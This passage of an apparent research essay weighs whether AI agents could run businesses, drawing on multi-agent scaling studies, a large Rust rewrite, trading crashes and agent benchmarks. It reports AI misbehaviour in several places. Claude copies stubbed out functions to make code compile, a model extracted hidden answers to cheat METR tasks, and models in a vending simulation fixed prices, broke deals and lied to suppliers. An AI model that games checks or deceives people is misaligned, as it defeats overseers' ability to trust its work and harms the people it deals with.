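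Brooks also proposed a smaller structure, modelled on a surgical team, in which specialists support one person who controls the design. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, tried a version of it with AI agents that build web applications. A coordinator divided the work, passed on results and combined them, and specialists contacted each other directly only when one task depended on another. The agents took longer than those in other arrangements, but they processed a similar amount of text and produced applications of similar quality.

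### Why cheaper coordination could enlarge firms

Coordination costs also affect how large a firm can get. In *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), Hadfield and Koh revisit the old economic question of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. A firm that could keep growing would have a strong reason to, because it might become a monopoly. The usual answers are that managers can't keep track of everything, employees know things they can't easily explain, and some people avoid work when nobody is watching.

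Hadfield and Koh argue that many of these limits come from human nature and might not apply to AI agents. Software can exchange information almost instantly, and developers could train agents not to shirk, which would make much supervision unnecessary. An improvement that one agent learns can also spread to every other agent in the firm. A bigger firm would do more work, collect more data from it, improve its agents faster and have lower costs, which would help it grow further.

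Cheaper coordination could also let one firm enter many industries. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which firms merge to combine their capabilities or split to separate them. In the model, as the cost of keeping different capabilities in one firm falls, the economy can shift suddenly from many specialised firms to a few very large ones. This matters more to the ordinary-plan claim than a few percentage points of efficiency, because an AI-run bookkeeping firm could move into law, insurance and property without becoming harder to manage.

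Hadfield and Koh present these as possibilities for economists to study, and they note that a large firm doesn't necessarily have market power. The argument also depends on whether one firm can coordinate more cheaply than its competitors. If they can all use the same agents, they can all expand, and they may end up competing in more markets instead of one firm taking over. Agents may also be less cooperative than their developers intend. Hadfield and Koh mention that agents could cheat in ways people can't detect, so a firm might have to spend what it saves on supervising people to supervise software.

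### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of agent teams, shows how much the benefit of extra copies depends on the task. It compares single agents with four kinds of team. In the first, the agents work separately and the system joins their answers together. In the second, a coordinator gives out tasks and checks the results. In the third, the agents discuss the problem until they agree. The fourth combines a coordinator with some discussion. The 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of team, model and test, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

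| Test | Single agent's success rate | Change with the best kind of team | Change with the worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Running a computer by typed commands | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

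The changes are relative. The best team in financial analysis raised the success rate from 34.9% to 63.1%, which is a change of about +81%. Across all tests and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis benefited because it splits naturally into separate tasks. One agent could read the news about a merger, another could read the companies' official filings, and a third could assess the effect on operations. In the Minecraft test, a single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and make the object in three steps. A team split those steps among different agents, two of which did unnecessary work, and used up its computing on messages about the work.

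Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room for improvement to offset the burden of coordination. This threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and test used to check it. The threshold is still tentative because the relationship behind it weakens when the analysis accounts for having only six tests.

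Communication grew faster than team size. The number of reasoning steps rose roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72. A single agent took about 7 steps, and the fitted curve implies about 157 for ten agents. Kim and colleagues conclude that, with a fixed amount of computing, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for its own reasoning.

However, these results are a poor guide to what an expanding firm could do, because Kim and colleagues gave a team and a single agent the same total computing budget. Their comparison shows how best to divide a fixed amount of computing, but an AI-run firm that hires more copies would normally rent more computing for them. The budget was also small, averaging 4,800 tokens per attempt, which is about ten minutes of work by Epoch AI's measure of a human working day. Coordination takes up a much smaller share of a project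 that lasts for weeks, although longer projects give misunderstandings more time to accumulate.

Wu and colleagues tested groups of 1 to 32 agents on eight web applications, including an online shop and a library system. Token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, while total use kept rising as the group grew. Lower use per agent can be a sign of efficiency, but it can also mean that each agent had less to do. Token counts don't measure how much the group produced, so the result doesn't show that eight is the best team size.

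Much larger groups of agents can at least communicate. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

### Shared mistakes and shared knowledge

A firm could also use extra copies to get more opinions on a difficult decision, such as whether to buy a competitor. If a thousand people estimate the competitor's value independently, their errors mostly cancel out in the average. Copies of the same model make many of the same errors, so fewer of them cancel out.

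The size of this effect depends on the correlation ρ between any two copies' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging N equally accurate estimates with correlated errors reduces the variance of the error to (1 + (N − 1)ρ) ÷ N of what a single estimate would have. Averaging independent estimates reduces it to 1 ÷ N. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the copies are worth:

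**effective number of independent votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)**

If ρ is 0.2, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent opinions, and a thousand or even a million are worth about 5, because the number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the limit is 100 opinions. These correlations are illustrative, and the real value will differ between tasks. The formula is exact for averages of numerical estimates but approximate for yes-or-no votes.

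Correlation between copies doesn't reduce the average amount of work they do. A thousand copies can still complete a thousand tax returns, but if they misread a new tax rule, all thousand returns may be wrong, and the firm may face a thousand claims in the same month. Hadfield and Koh extend this to whole economies, where copies of one agent in many firms could make mistakes that don't cancel out.

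Copies can still catch some of each other's mistakes. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams whose members or coordinator checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than a single agent, while separate agents whose answers nobody compared made 4.6% more. A firm might mix different models to make their mistakes less correlated, but a weaker model also makes more mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested 13 such combinations on the web research test. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. Mixed teams that discussed the problem scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member.

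Copies are similar, which makes them poor sources of second opinions but easy to work with. They share the same knowledge and habits, so they need fewer explanations, write in the same style and can continue each other's unfinished work. A human firm spends years building up common methods and loses some of them when staff leave. An AI-run firm can write a method down once and give it to every copy. This benefit is largest in routine work, where the firm wants every branch to do the same thing. Correlated errors do the most harm in rare, large decisions, such as acquisitions, and ordinary plans depend more on such decisions as the firm grows.

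### Sixty-four copies and one engineer

A large software project from May 2026 shows what many copies can do under good conditions. Jarred Sumner translated Bun, a tool he created for running and building JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust, which automatically prevents many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that this took 11 days, with about 50 automated workflows and up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude running at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used a version of Claude that the company had not yet released.

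The original had about 535,000 lines of code in 1,448 files. Before the translation started, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for all the copies. Other copies read every file to work out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory. Sumner then tried the method on three files before applying it to the rest.

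The first full run went wrong within about two minutes. All the copies were working in the same folder, and some used commands that set aside or erased the others' work. The disk was too small to give each copy its own folder, so Sumner divided the copies among four folders and banned the commands that had caused the trouble. Later, when he asked the copies to make the code compile (turn into a working program), some replaced difficult functions with empty ones or wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the copies that reviewed the code to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment, and a few hours later both problems had stopped.

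The copies spent more effort checking than writing. While fixing some 16,000 compiler errors, the 64 copies worked in groups of four. In each group, one copy wrote a fix, two looked for faults in it, and one applied the corrections, so only 16 copies were writing new fixes. The reviewers saw the changed code but not the writer's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept a mistake just because the explanation sounded convincing. But they were also copies of Claude, so they might miss the same mistakes as the writer.

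The final version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks on some systems. Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, and the team later fixed them all. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 Rust files inside the installed version of Anthropic's Claude Code, which supports Sumner's statement that the new Bun is already in everyday use.

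Sumner estimates that the computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Three engineers work a combined total of roughly 700 days in a year, and 64 copies running for 11 days would amount to 704 days of machine time. On those figures, a copy running around the clock did about as much in a day as an engineer would, including all the checking. The project finished about 33 times sooner than it would have with three engineers because many more workers were active at once. This is strong evidence that 64 copies can divide a large task efficiently, although it depends on Sumner's own estimate of the human time.

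The task suited copies unusually well. The old code was a complete specification, the work divided into files, and the copies could use tests to check quickly whether they had succeeded. Few business plans have anything similar. A bookkeeping firm, for example, has no set of tests that would show whether it should open an office in another city. The project also had an engineer who knew the program better than anyone and spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and correcting them.

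### Reviewers, releases and users

In an ordinary company, people soon have to check the extra output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year. The measure was pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before accepting it.

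He and colleagues studied records of 196,212 pull requests and 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using it, and allowed for other causes by comparing with developers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, and He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry.

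The total number of pull requests rose 3.1 times, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company filled the gap mostly with automated review:

| Share of pull requests | Before the increase | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |

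The share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed about the same. The new pull requests were larger and included more features and fixes, which suggests that developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. But these measures don't show whether the extra code was valuable, and some faults may take longer to appear.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, a factor of about 20, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. If spending were a good measure of the number of copies, λ would be only about 0.18. The true figure is probably higher, because the spending figures leave out another AI tool that developers also used at the beginning of the period. The calculation mostly shows how little extra copies add when the number of people directing and checking them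 barely changes.

AI review doesn't necessarily remove the bottleneck. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews. Its results don't support the idea that AI review solves the volume problem, and its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to check. An AI-run firm could drop human review, but the copies that checked the work might share the blind spots of the copies that wrote it, and any faults they missed would reach clients.

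The gap widens as software moves from code to users. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly. Some of the new software may need more time to find users, and a program can be valuable to its owner even if nobody downloads it. But a firm that depends on sales needs users, and they have no more time to try new products than before.

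## High-frequency trading as a test of machine speed

A software company has to wait for people to try its product, but in financial markets programs can trade directly with each other. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell within thousandths or millionths of a second. They follow the old strategies of buying low, selling high, and quoting prices to others for a small margin. High-frequency trading is the best-documented case of an ordinary plan carried out far faster than people can act, although most of the programs are narrow tools, not agents that could found a firm.

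In the 1990s people on trading floors still handled most transactions. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) describe in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* how software has since replaced them in nearly all large markets, while trading has become cheaper. Speed gave machines an overwhelming advantage over human traders, but it may not give the same advantage to a firm whose competitors also use machines.

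### One trade, step by step

A market maker is a firm that continually offers to both buy and sell a share, and earns the spread, which is the difference between the two prices. Suppose a share trades on two exchanges, A and B. Buyers offer £9.99 and sellers ask £10.00 on both.

1. On exchange A, a pension fund buys a large number of shares and uses up the cheapest offers. Other buyers there now bid £10.03.
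2. On exchange B, a market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at £10.00. This quote is stale, because the share now fetches more on A.
3. Several trading firms see the new price on A at almost the same moment, and each sends B an order for the 1,000 shares. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer.
4. B's computer processes the messages one at a time. If a trading firm's order comes first, the firm buys at £10.00, sells on A at £10.03 and makes £30 before fees. If the cancellation comes first, the market maker loses nothing.
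5. Everyone else gets a message that they were too late.

This is called latency arbitrage, after latency, the delay before a firm's response reaches the exchange. The winning firm needs no private information about the company, because everyone saw the same price. It makes £30 whether it arrived a second or a millionth of a second ahead, and the runner-up gets nothing. Market makers cover such losses by quoting wider spreads, so ordinary investors pay for them.

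### Shorter opportunities, unchanged profit

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) studied a similar trade between a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. The two prices normally move together, but over a thousandth of a second they often don't. A fast program can sell whichever has become more expensive and buy the other before its price catches up.

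According to a Richmond Fed summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit from each opportunity stayed about the same. Budish and colleagues estimated that this one trade was worth roughly $75 million a year.

Competition here cut the time available to collect the profit by a factor of about fourteen, whereas it normally cuts the profit itself. The amount stayed the same because it depends on how far one price jumps before the other follows, and faster traders don't change the size of the jumps. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to respond could have caught a typical opportunity in 2005 but would have been much too late by 2011, so firms had to become faster just to keep making the same profit.

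### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts, so researchers could not see who lost these races. Aquilina and colleagues obtained all of the roughly 2.2 billion messages sent between traders and the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015. In their main analysis, they counted an event as a race if at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer in the same share, at the same price and at nearly the same time, and some succeeded while others failed.

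| Measure | Main estimate |
|---|---|
| Races in each FTSE 100 share | 537 a day, or about one a minute |
| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of a race | About £2 |
| Races won by the top three firms | 55% |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Total value in UK share markets | About £60 million a year |
| Total value in share markets worldwide | About $5 billion a year |

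Light travels only about 3 kilometres in 10 millionths of a second. With margins this small, chance variation inside the exchange's computers decided some races. In about 4% of races, the winner's message had reached the exchange after the first loser's. About a fifth of races showed a loss for the winner one second later.

The top six firms also accounted for 87% of the losing attempts, so they were mostly racing one another. However, participants outside the six made more than half of the offers taken in races, so much of the money moved from slower participants to the fastest firms.

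To get the worldwide figure, the researchers assumed that races elsewhere are worth about as much, relative to trading volume, as in London. The figure ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how they define a race, and excludes futures, bonds and currencies. Futures markets show signs of similar races. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) reports gaps of a few millionths of a second between transactions at CME, the Chicago futures exchange. But the public data leave out failed orders, which would be needed to confirm that firms were racing.

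### Being faster than whom?

*Risk and return in high-frequency trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2019) finds that differences in relative speed account for large differences in firms' trading performance. Firms did better after they moved up the speed ranking by upgrading their colocation, which means keeping their own computers inside or beside the exchange's data centre. A firm that doesn't upgrade can fall in the ranking when a competitor does.

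An earlier draft of *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* reports that a few firms earned a large share of revenue and that this share did not decline over five years. New entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the business. This gives some support to the fear that an early lead in machine speed could become permanent, but two things limit the value of such a lead.

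One limit is the amount of trading that other people do. In London, the profits from races came to about £42 for every £1 million traded, and trading volume alone explained about 81% of the daily variation in those profits. A firm that won every race in Britain would have made about £60 million a year, and doubling its speed again would have added nothing. To earn more, it would have needed more trading by others or a different strategy. The Omega Team in Tegmark's story met the same kind of capacity limit.

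The other is the cost of racing. Firms pay for microwave links between cities, specialised chips and rooftop space next to exchanges. Suppose two equally fast firms share a prize of £10 million a year, and an upgrade costs £3 million a year. If only one upgrades, it makes £7 million and its competitor makes nothing. If both upgrade, they are equally fast again and make £2 million each, instead of £5 million each without the upgrades. Each firm does better by upgrading, whatever the other does, so both upgrade and spend £6 million of the £10 million on equipment. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes the real race as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind.

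An AI-run firm whose competitors were all human would have a large advantage, as the first trading programs did in a market still run by people. That advantage would shrink as competitors rented copies of similar AIs. How long this took would matter more than how much faster than people the copies were.

### Jane Street's billions

A worldwide prize of $5 billion is small compared with what the largest trading firms earn. Jane Street, a New York market maker with about 3,500 employees, had net trading revenue of $39.6 billion in 2025, or about $11 million per employee, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street's $40 bn trading revenue tops rivals* (2026). By the end of July 2026 it had made more than $40 billion that year, despite losing $15 billion in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Jane Street Still on Record Pace After $15 Billion July Loss*. The figures for 2026 come from unnamed people familiar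 with the firm.

Jane Street's 2025 revenue was about eight times the estimated value of all latency arbitrage in the world's share markets. Even the highest estimate for 2020, an exceptionally busy year, was $11.4 billion. The comparison is rough because Jane Street also trades bonds, options and commodities, for which nobody has made a comparable estimate. Still, races to reach stale quotes are unlikely to explain most of its income.

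In *Selon certaines sources, Jane Street aurait enregistré des revenus de trading record*, a Reuters report translated into French, Sen attributes Jane Street's record first quarter of 2026 largely to medium-frequency trading, in which machines hold positions for anything from a few minutes to several days. The firm also gained from its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. It has never raised outside capital, and its structure lets it take large positions and hold them until they pay off.

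Speed still matters to such firms, because a market maker that is slow to cancel stale quotes keeps losing money on them. Virtu, another large market maker, earned about $9 million a day from market making in the third quarter of 2026 and plans to keep improving its infrastructure to stay competitive, according to Benzinga's *Virtu Finl Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). None of these accounts shows how much of the income comes from speed. They suggest that a firm needs speed to stay in the business, but earns most of its money through good pricing, plenty of capital and a willingness to take risks.

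That supports the ordinary-plan claim better than the race studies do. A few thousand people with good software can make tens of billions of dollars a year from familiar strategies. But large positions can also lose a lot of money. Part of Jane Street's July loss came from Asian shares that fell gradually while its usual hedges (positions meant to offset losses) failed, so reacting a few millionths of a second sooner would have made little difference.

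### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of leading US companies fell by nearly 1,000 points during the afternoon and recovered most of the loss within minutes. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. In New York time, the sequence was:

- **2:32 p.m.:** A mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.
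- **The next few minutes:** High-frequency firms bought many of the contracts and then sold them again, because they didn't want to hold large positions. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
- **2:45:13 to 2:45:27:** High-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, mostly passing them back and forth. Altogether they bought only about 200 more than they sold.
- **2:45:28:** An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.
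- **Until about 3:00 p.m.:** Many market makers in individual shares had paused their programs or withdrawn. Some shares traded for a cent, and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

This could happen without any program malfunctioning. The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign that there were plenty of buyers, but much of that trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. Researchers still disagree about how much Navinder Sarao, a London trader, contributed that day. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to misleading the futures market with orders he intended to cancel.

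### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A fault inside a single firm can be just as fast. In July 2012 Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its customers' orders to exchanges. According to the SEC's later order against the firm, a technician forgot the eighth, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software used the same signal that had once switched that function on.

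Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, but nobody acted on them. When trading began at 9:30, the eighth server started sending orders and didn't stop when it had bought or sold enough. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers. This made matters worse, because the old function then started on those servers too.

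In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and survived only because investors put in new money. A competitor bought it the following year.

A human trader who misunderstood an instruction could also have lost a lot of money, but would have needed far longer to make 4 million trades, and a colleague would probably have noticed the mistake. Knight's staff noticed the problem but couldn't find its cause quickly enough. The trouble began on only one of Knight's eight servers, whereas copies of one AI model tend to share their mistakes.

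### What markets did about speed

Regulators and exchanges have responded with three main kinds of safeguard. One is the circuit breaker, which pauses trading after a large price move. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best evidence for circuit breakers, although one event can't show that the price would have kept falling without it. After the crash, US regulators introduced similar pauses for individual shares. But on 24 August 2015 these pauses halted trading almost 1,300 times, which made it harder to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

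Pre-trade risk checks block orders that would break a limit before they reach the exchange. The SEC required brokers to use such checks before Knight's loss. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. The SEC fined the firm $12 million. A spending limit for an AI agent would be as useless as Knight's if it only produced a warning for someone to read later.

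Speed bumps briefly delay orders. IEX, a US exchange, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second, which gives its computers time to update certain quotes before a fast trader can reach them. The effect on the wider market is less clear. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) cites a model by Brolley and Cimon in which a delay on one exchange concentrates trading by better-informed participants on a faster one.

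Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change, the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then matches them all at a single price. Being 10 millionths of a second faster would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before the cut-off, which is one chance in 10,000. Otherwise, everyone who wanted the stale offer would be in the same auction and would have to compete on price. In the worked trade, they would bid the price up from £10.00 towards £10.03, and the market maker would lose little or nothing.

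Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. In a letter to regulators, Budish and colleagues say batch auctions should also make small flash crashes less likely. Both claims rely partly on theory, because few markets have tried the design. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that major exchanges hadn't adopted it, although some had tested related ideas. The firms that profit from the races have good reason to keep the present system.

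So the safeguards that slow trading in an emergency were adopted quickly, but the reform that would have removed the profit from speed was not. An exchange can also impose a pause more easily than most institutions could, since every order passes through its computers. There is no comparable way to pause all the firms in a city or all the letters to a legislature.

### Founding firms and lobbying

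| Feature of fast trading | Founding a firm | Lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| The other side has already made an offer that a program can accept | True of cloud servers and online advertising, but not of most clients or bank loans | No, because an official has to decide |
| Whoever arrives first takes everything | Sometimes, as with a web address, a patent or the only vacant shop | Rarely, although an early proposal can shape the debate |
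| The result is known almost at once | No, it often takes months or years | No, a law can take years to pass |
| Mistakes can multiply before anyone reacts | Yes, if an agent can sign contracts or spend money without approval | Yes, if copies send the same false claim to many officials |

Trading is an unusually favourable case for speed because it involves almost no waiting. An exchange accepts an order from anyone who meets its rules, while a small business choosing a bookkeeper usually also considers whether the candidate seems trustworthy. If an AI agent sends its proposal within a second and a human competitor takes a day, the agent may win an impatient client, but a client who spends three weeks comparing offers will see both proposals before choosing.

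The importance of relative speed carries over better. If every bookkeeping firm can answer enquiries instantly, quick replies no longer win clients, and the clients get most of the benefit. But a faster bookkeeper that reduces clients' costs may also bring in business that didn't exist before, so its potential earnings, unlike those from a race for a stale quote, aren't fixed by a difference between two prices.

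The lesson about failure applies wherever people let agents act without approving each step. An agent that can place orders, hire contractors and sign leases could commit a firm to thousands of bad contracts overnight. Most contracts take longer to perform than a share trade, which leaves some time to cancel them or go to court. But exchanges have rules for cancelling obviously wrong trades, while a landlord may have no reason to let the firm out of a signed lease.

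## Whether AI agents can carry a business plan for months

An AI-run firm that signs a five-year lease has to pay rent every month, so the agent in charge must be as dependable in the eighth month as on the first day. Software doesn't get tired, but the agent must also keep to its aim, remember what it has promised, and notice and correct its mistakes. Memory is a problem because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. An agent that works for months therefore relies on notes, and it loses anything they leave out.

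### How small error rates add up

Suppose a plan has 100 steps, an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The agent's chance of completing it is:

**0.99^100 = 37%**

With 1,000 steps the chance falls to 0.004%. However, an agent that checks its work can repair some mistakes before they do any damage. If it repairs nine in ten, one step in 1,000 leaves a mistake unrepaired, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90%. The improvement is smaller if the agent can't undo some of the steps.

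| 100 steps, each 99% reliable | Chance of completing the plan |
|---|---|
| The agent repairs nothing | 37% |
| It repairs nine mistakes in ten | 90% |
| It repairs nine in ten, but 20 of the steps are irreversible | 75% |
| It repairs every mistake except those in the 20 irreversible steps | 82% |

Better repairs can't take an agent past the 82% in the last row. It can correct a wrong price the next day, but it may never recover a payment to a dishonest supplier, so it has to get the 20 irreversible steps right the first time. The firm could have a person approve those steps, though this would mean some waiting.

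Retrying also helps less than it would if failures were purely random. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

In another way, the arithmetic overstates the risk of failure, because most businesses survive many mistakes. A bookkeeping firm that underprices one service loses a little money and carries on. The 37% figure applies to sequences in which everything has to be right, such as a loan application that needs accurate accounts, valid documents and truthful answers.

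### METR's time horizons

METR measures how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer. It uses more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts 80%.

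A 16-hour horizon describes how difficult a task an agent can do, not how long it can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. Separate jobs don't add up to one long task, so a bookkeeper who prepares a thousand one-hour tax returns is still doing one-hour tasks.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit lay. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than that. The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the same model's 80% horizon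 at 4 hours.

If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, a 50% horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, which is close to Naam's figure. It would also imply a 99% horizon of 14 minutes and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing a task that takes a person a 160-hour working month. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones.

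Cheating makes the newest models harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected attempts to cheat more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. An agent that cheats in a business might meet its sales target by recording sales that never happened, and an owner who looked only at the total would think the plan was working.

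METR's original chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon doubling about every seven months, but it has doubled about every four months for more recent models. If the faster pace continued, the horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working month in about 13 months. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth came from that easier range, so it is a poor guide to how quickly the horizon will grow from hours to months.

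### Judgement and real work

In November 2026 METR published results from longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Models were weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. The same article says that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training works best where a computer can check the answer at once, but the result of a business decision such as opening a second office may take a year to appear.

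Companies' own records show much shorter horizons than METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's real research tasks without help:

| Human time the task would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

So an agent at OpenAI succeeded slightly less than half the time on work that would take a person two to four hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks. For agents at Google, the estimate is about 9 minutes.

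Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, whereas a specialist who knew the project might finish up to ten times faster. Naam argues that the gap is larger than this can explain, because real work is messier than a test with automatic marking. Running a firm is closer to the messy kind. However, success on the longer tasks at OpenAI, though still low, almost tripled in seven months.

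### A simulated year of vending

Andon Labs, an AI testing company, built Vending-Bench to test whether an agent can stay in business, which none of these other tests measures. In the second version, as Epoch AI describes it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. The score is an average over five runs.

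According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt if it misses ten days. Payments are irreversible. Over a run of 3,000 to 6,000 messages, the agent writes 60 to 100 million tokens but can hold only about 69,000 at once. If a human working day is 240,000 tokens, a run is roughly a year of work or more, and the agent can see less than a third of a day of it at any moment. It has to rely on notes and reminders for the rest.

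In the summer of 2026, Andon Labs had three models run competing simulated vending machines and email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

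The balance suggests that a current model can keep a very simple business going for thousands of messages. It is weaker evidence of how profitable the same conduct would be outside a simulation, where suppliers can stop dealing with a customer who lies and competitors who fix prices can end up in court. Newer models also don't always run the business better. Distill Intelligence, a news tracker, reports that Claude Fable 5 underperformed on Vending-Bench and formed price-fixing cartels in most runs.

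### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an AI agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They found that real customers haggle, joke and lie, whereas simulated customers buy according to a formula. The agent, which they named Claudius, was a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the instructions reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit from products bought from wholesalers and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claudius could take notes, search the web, set prices and talk to customers through the office messaging system.

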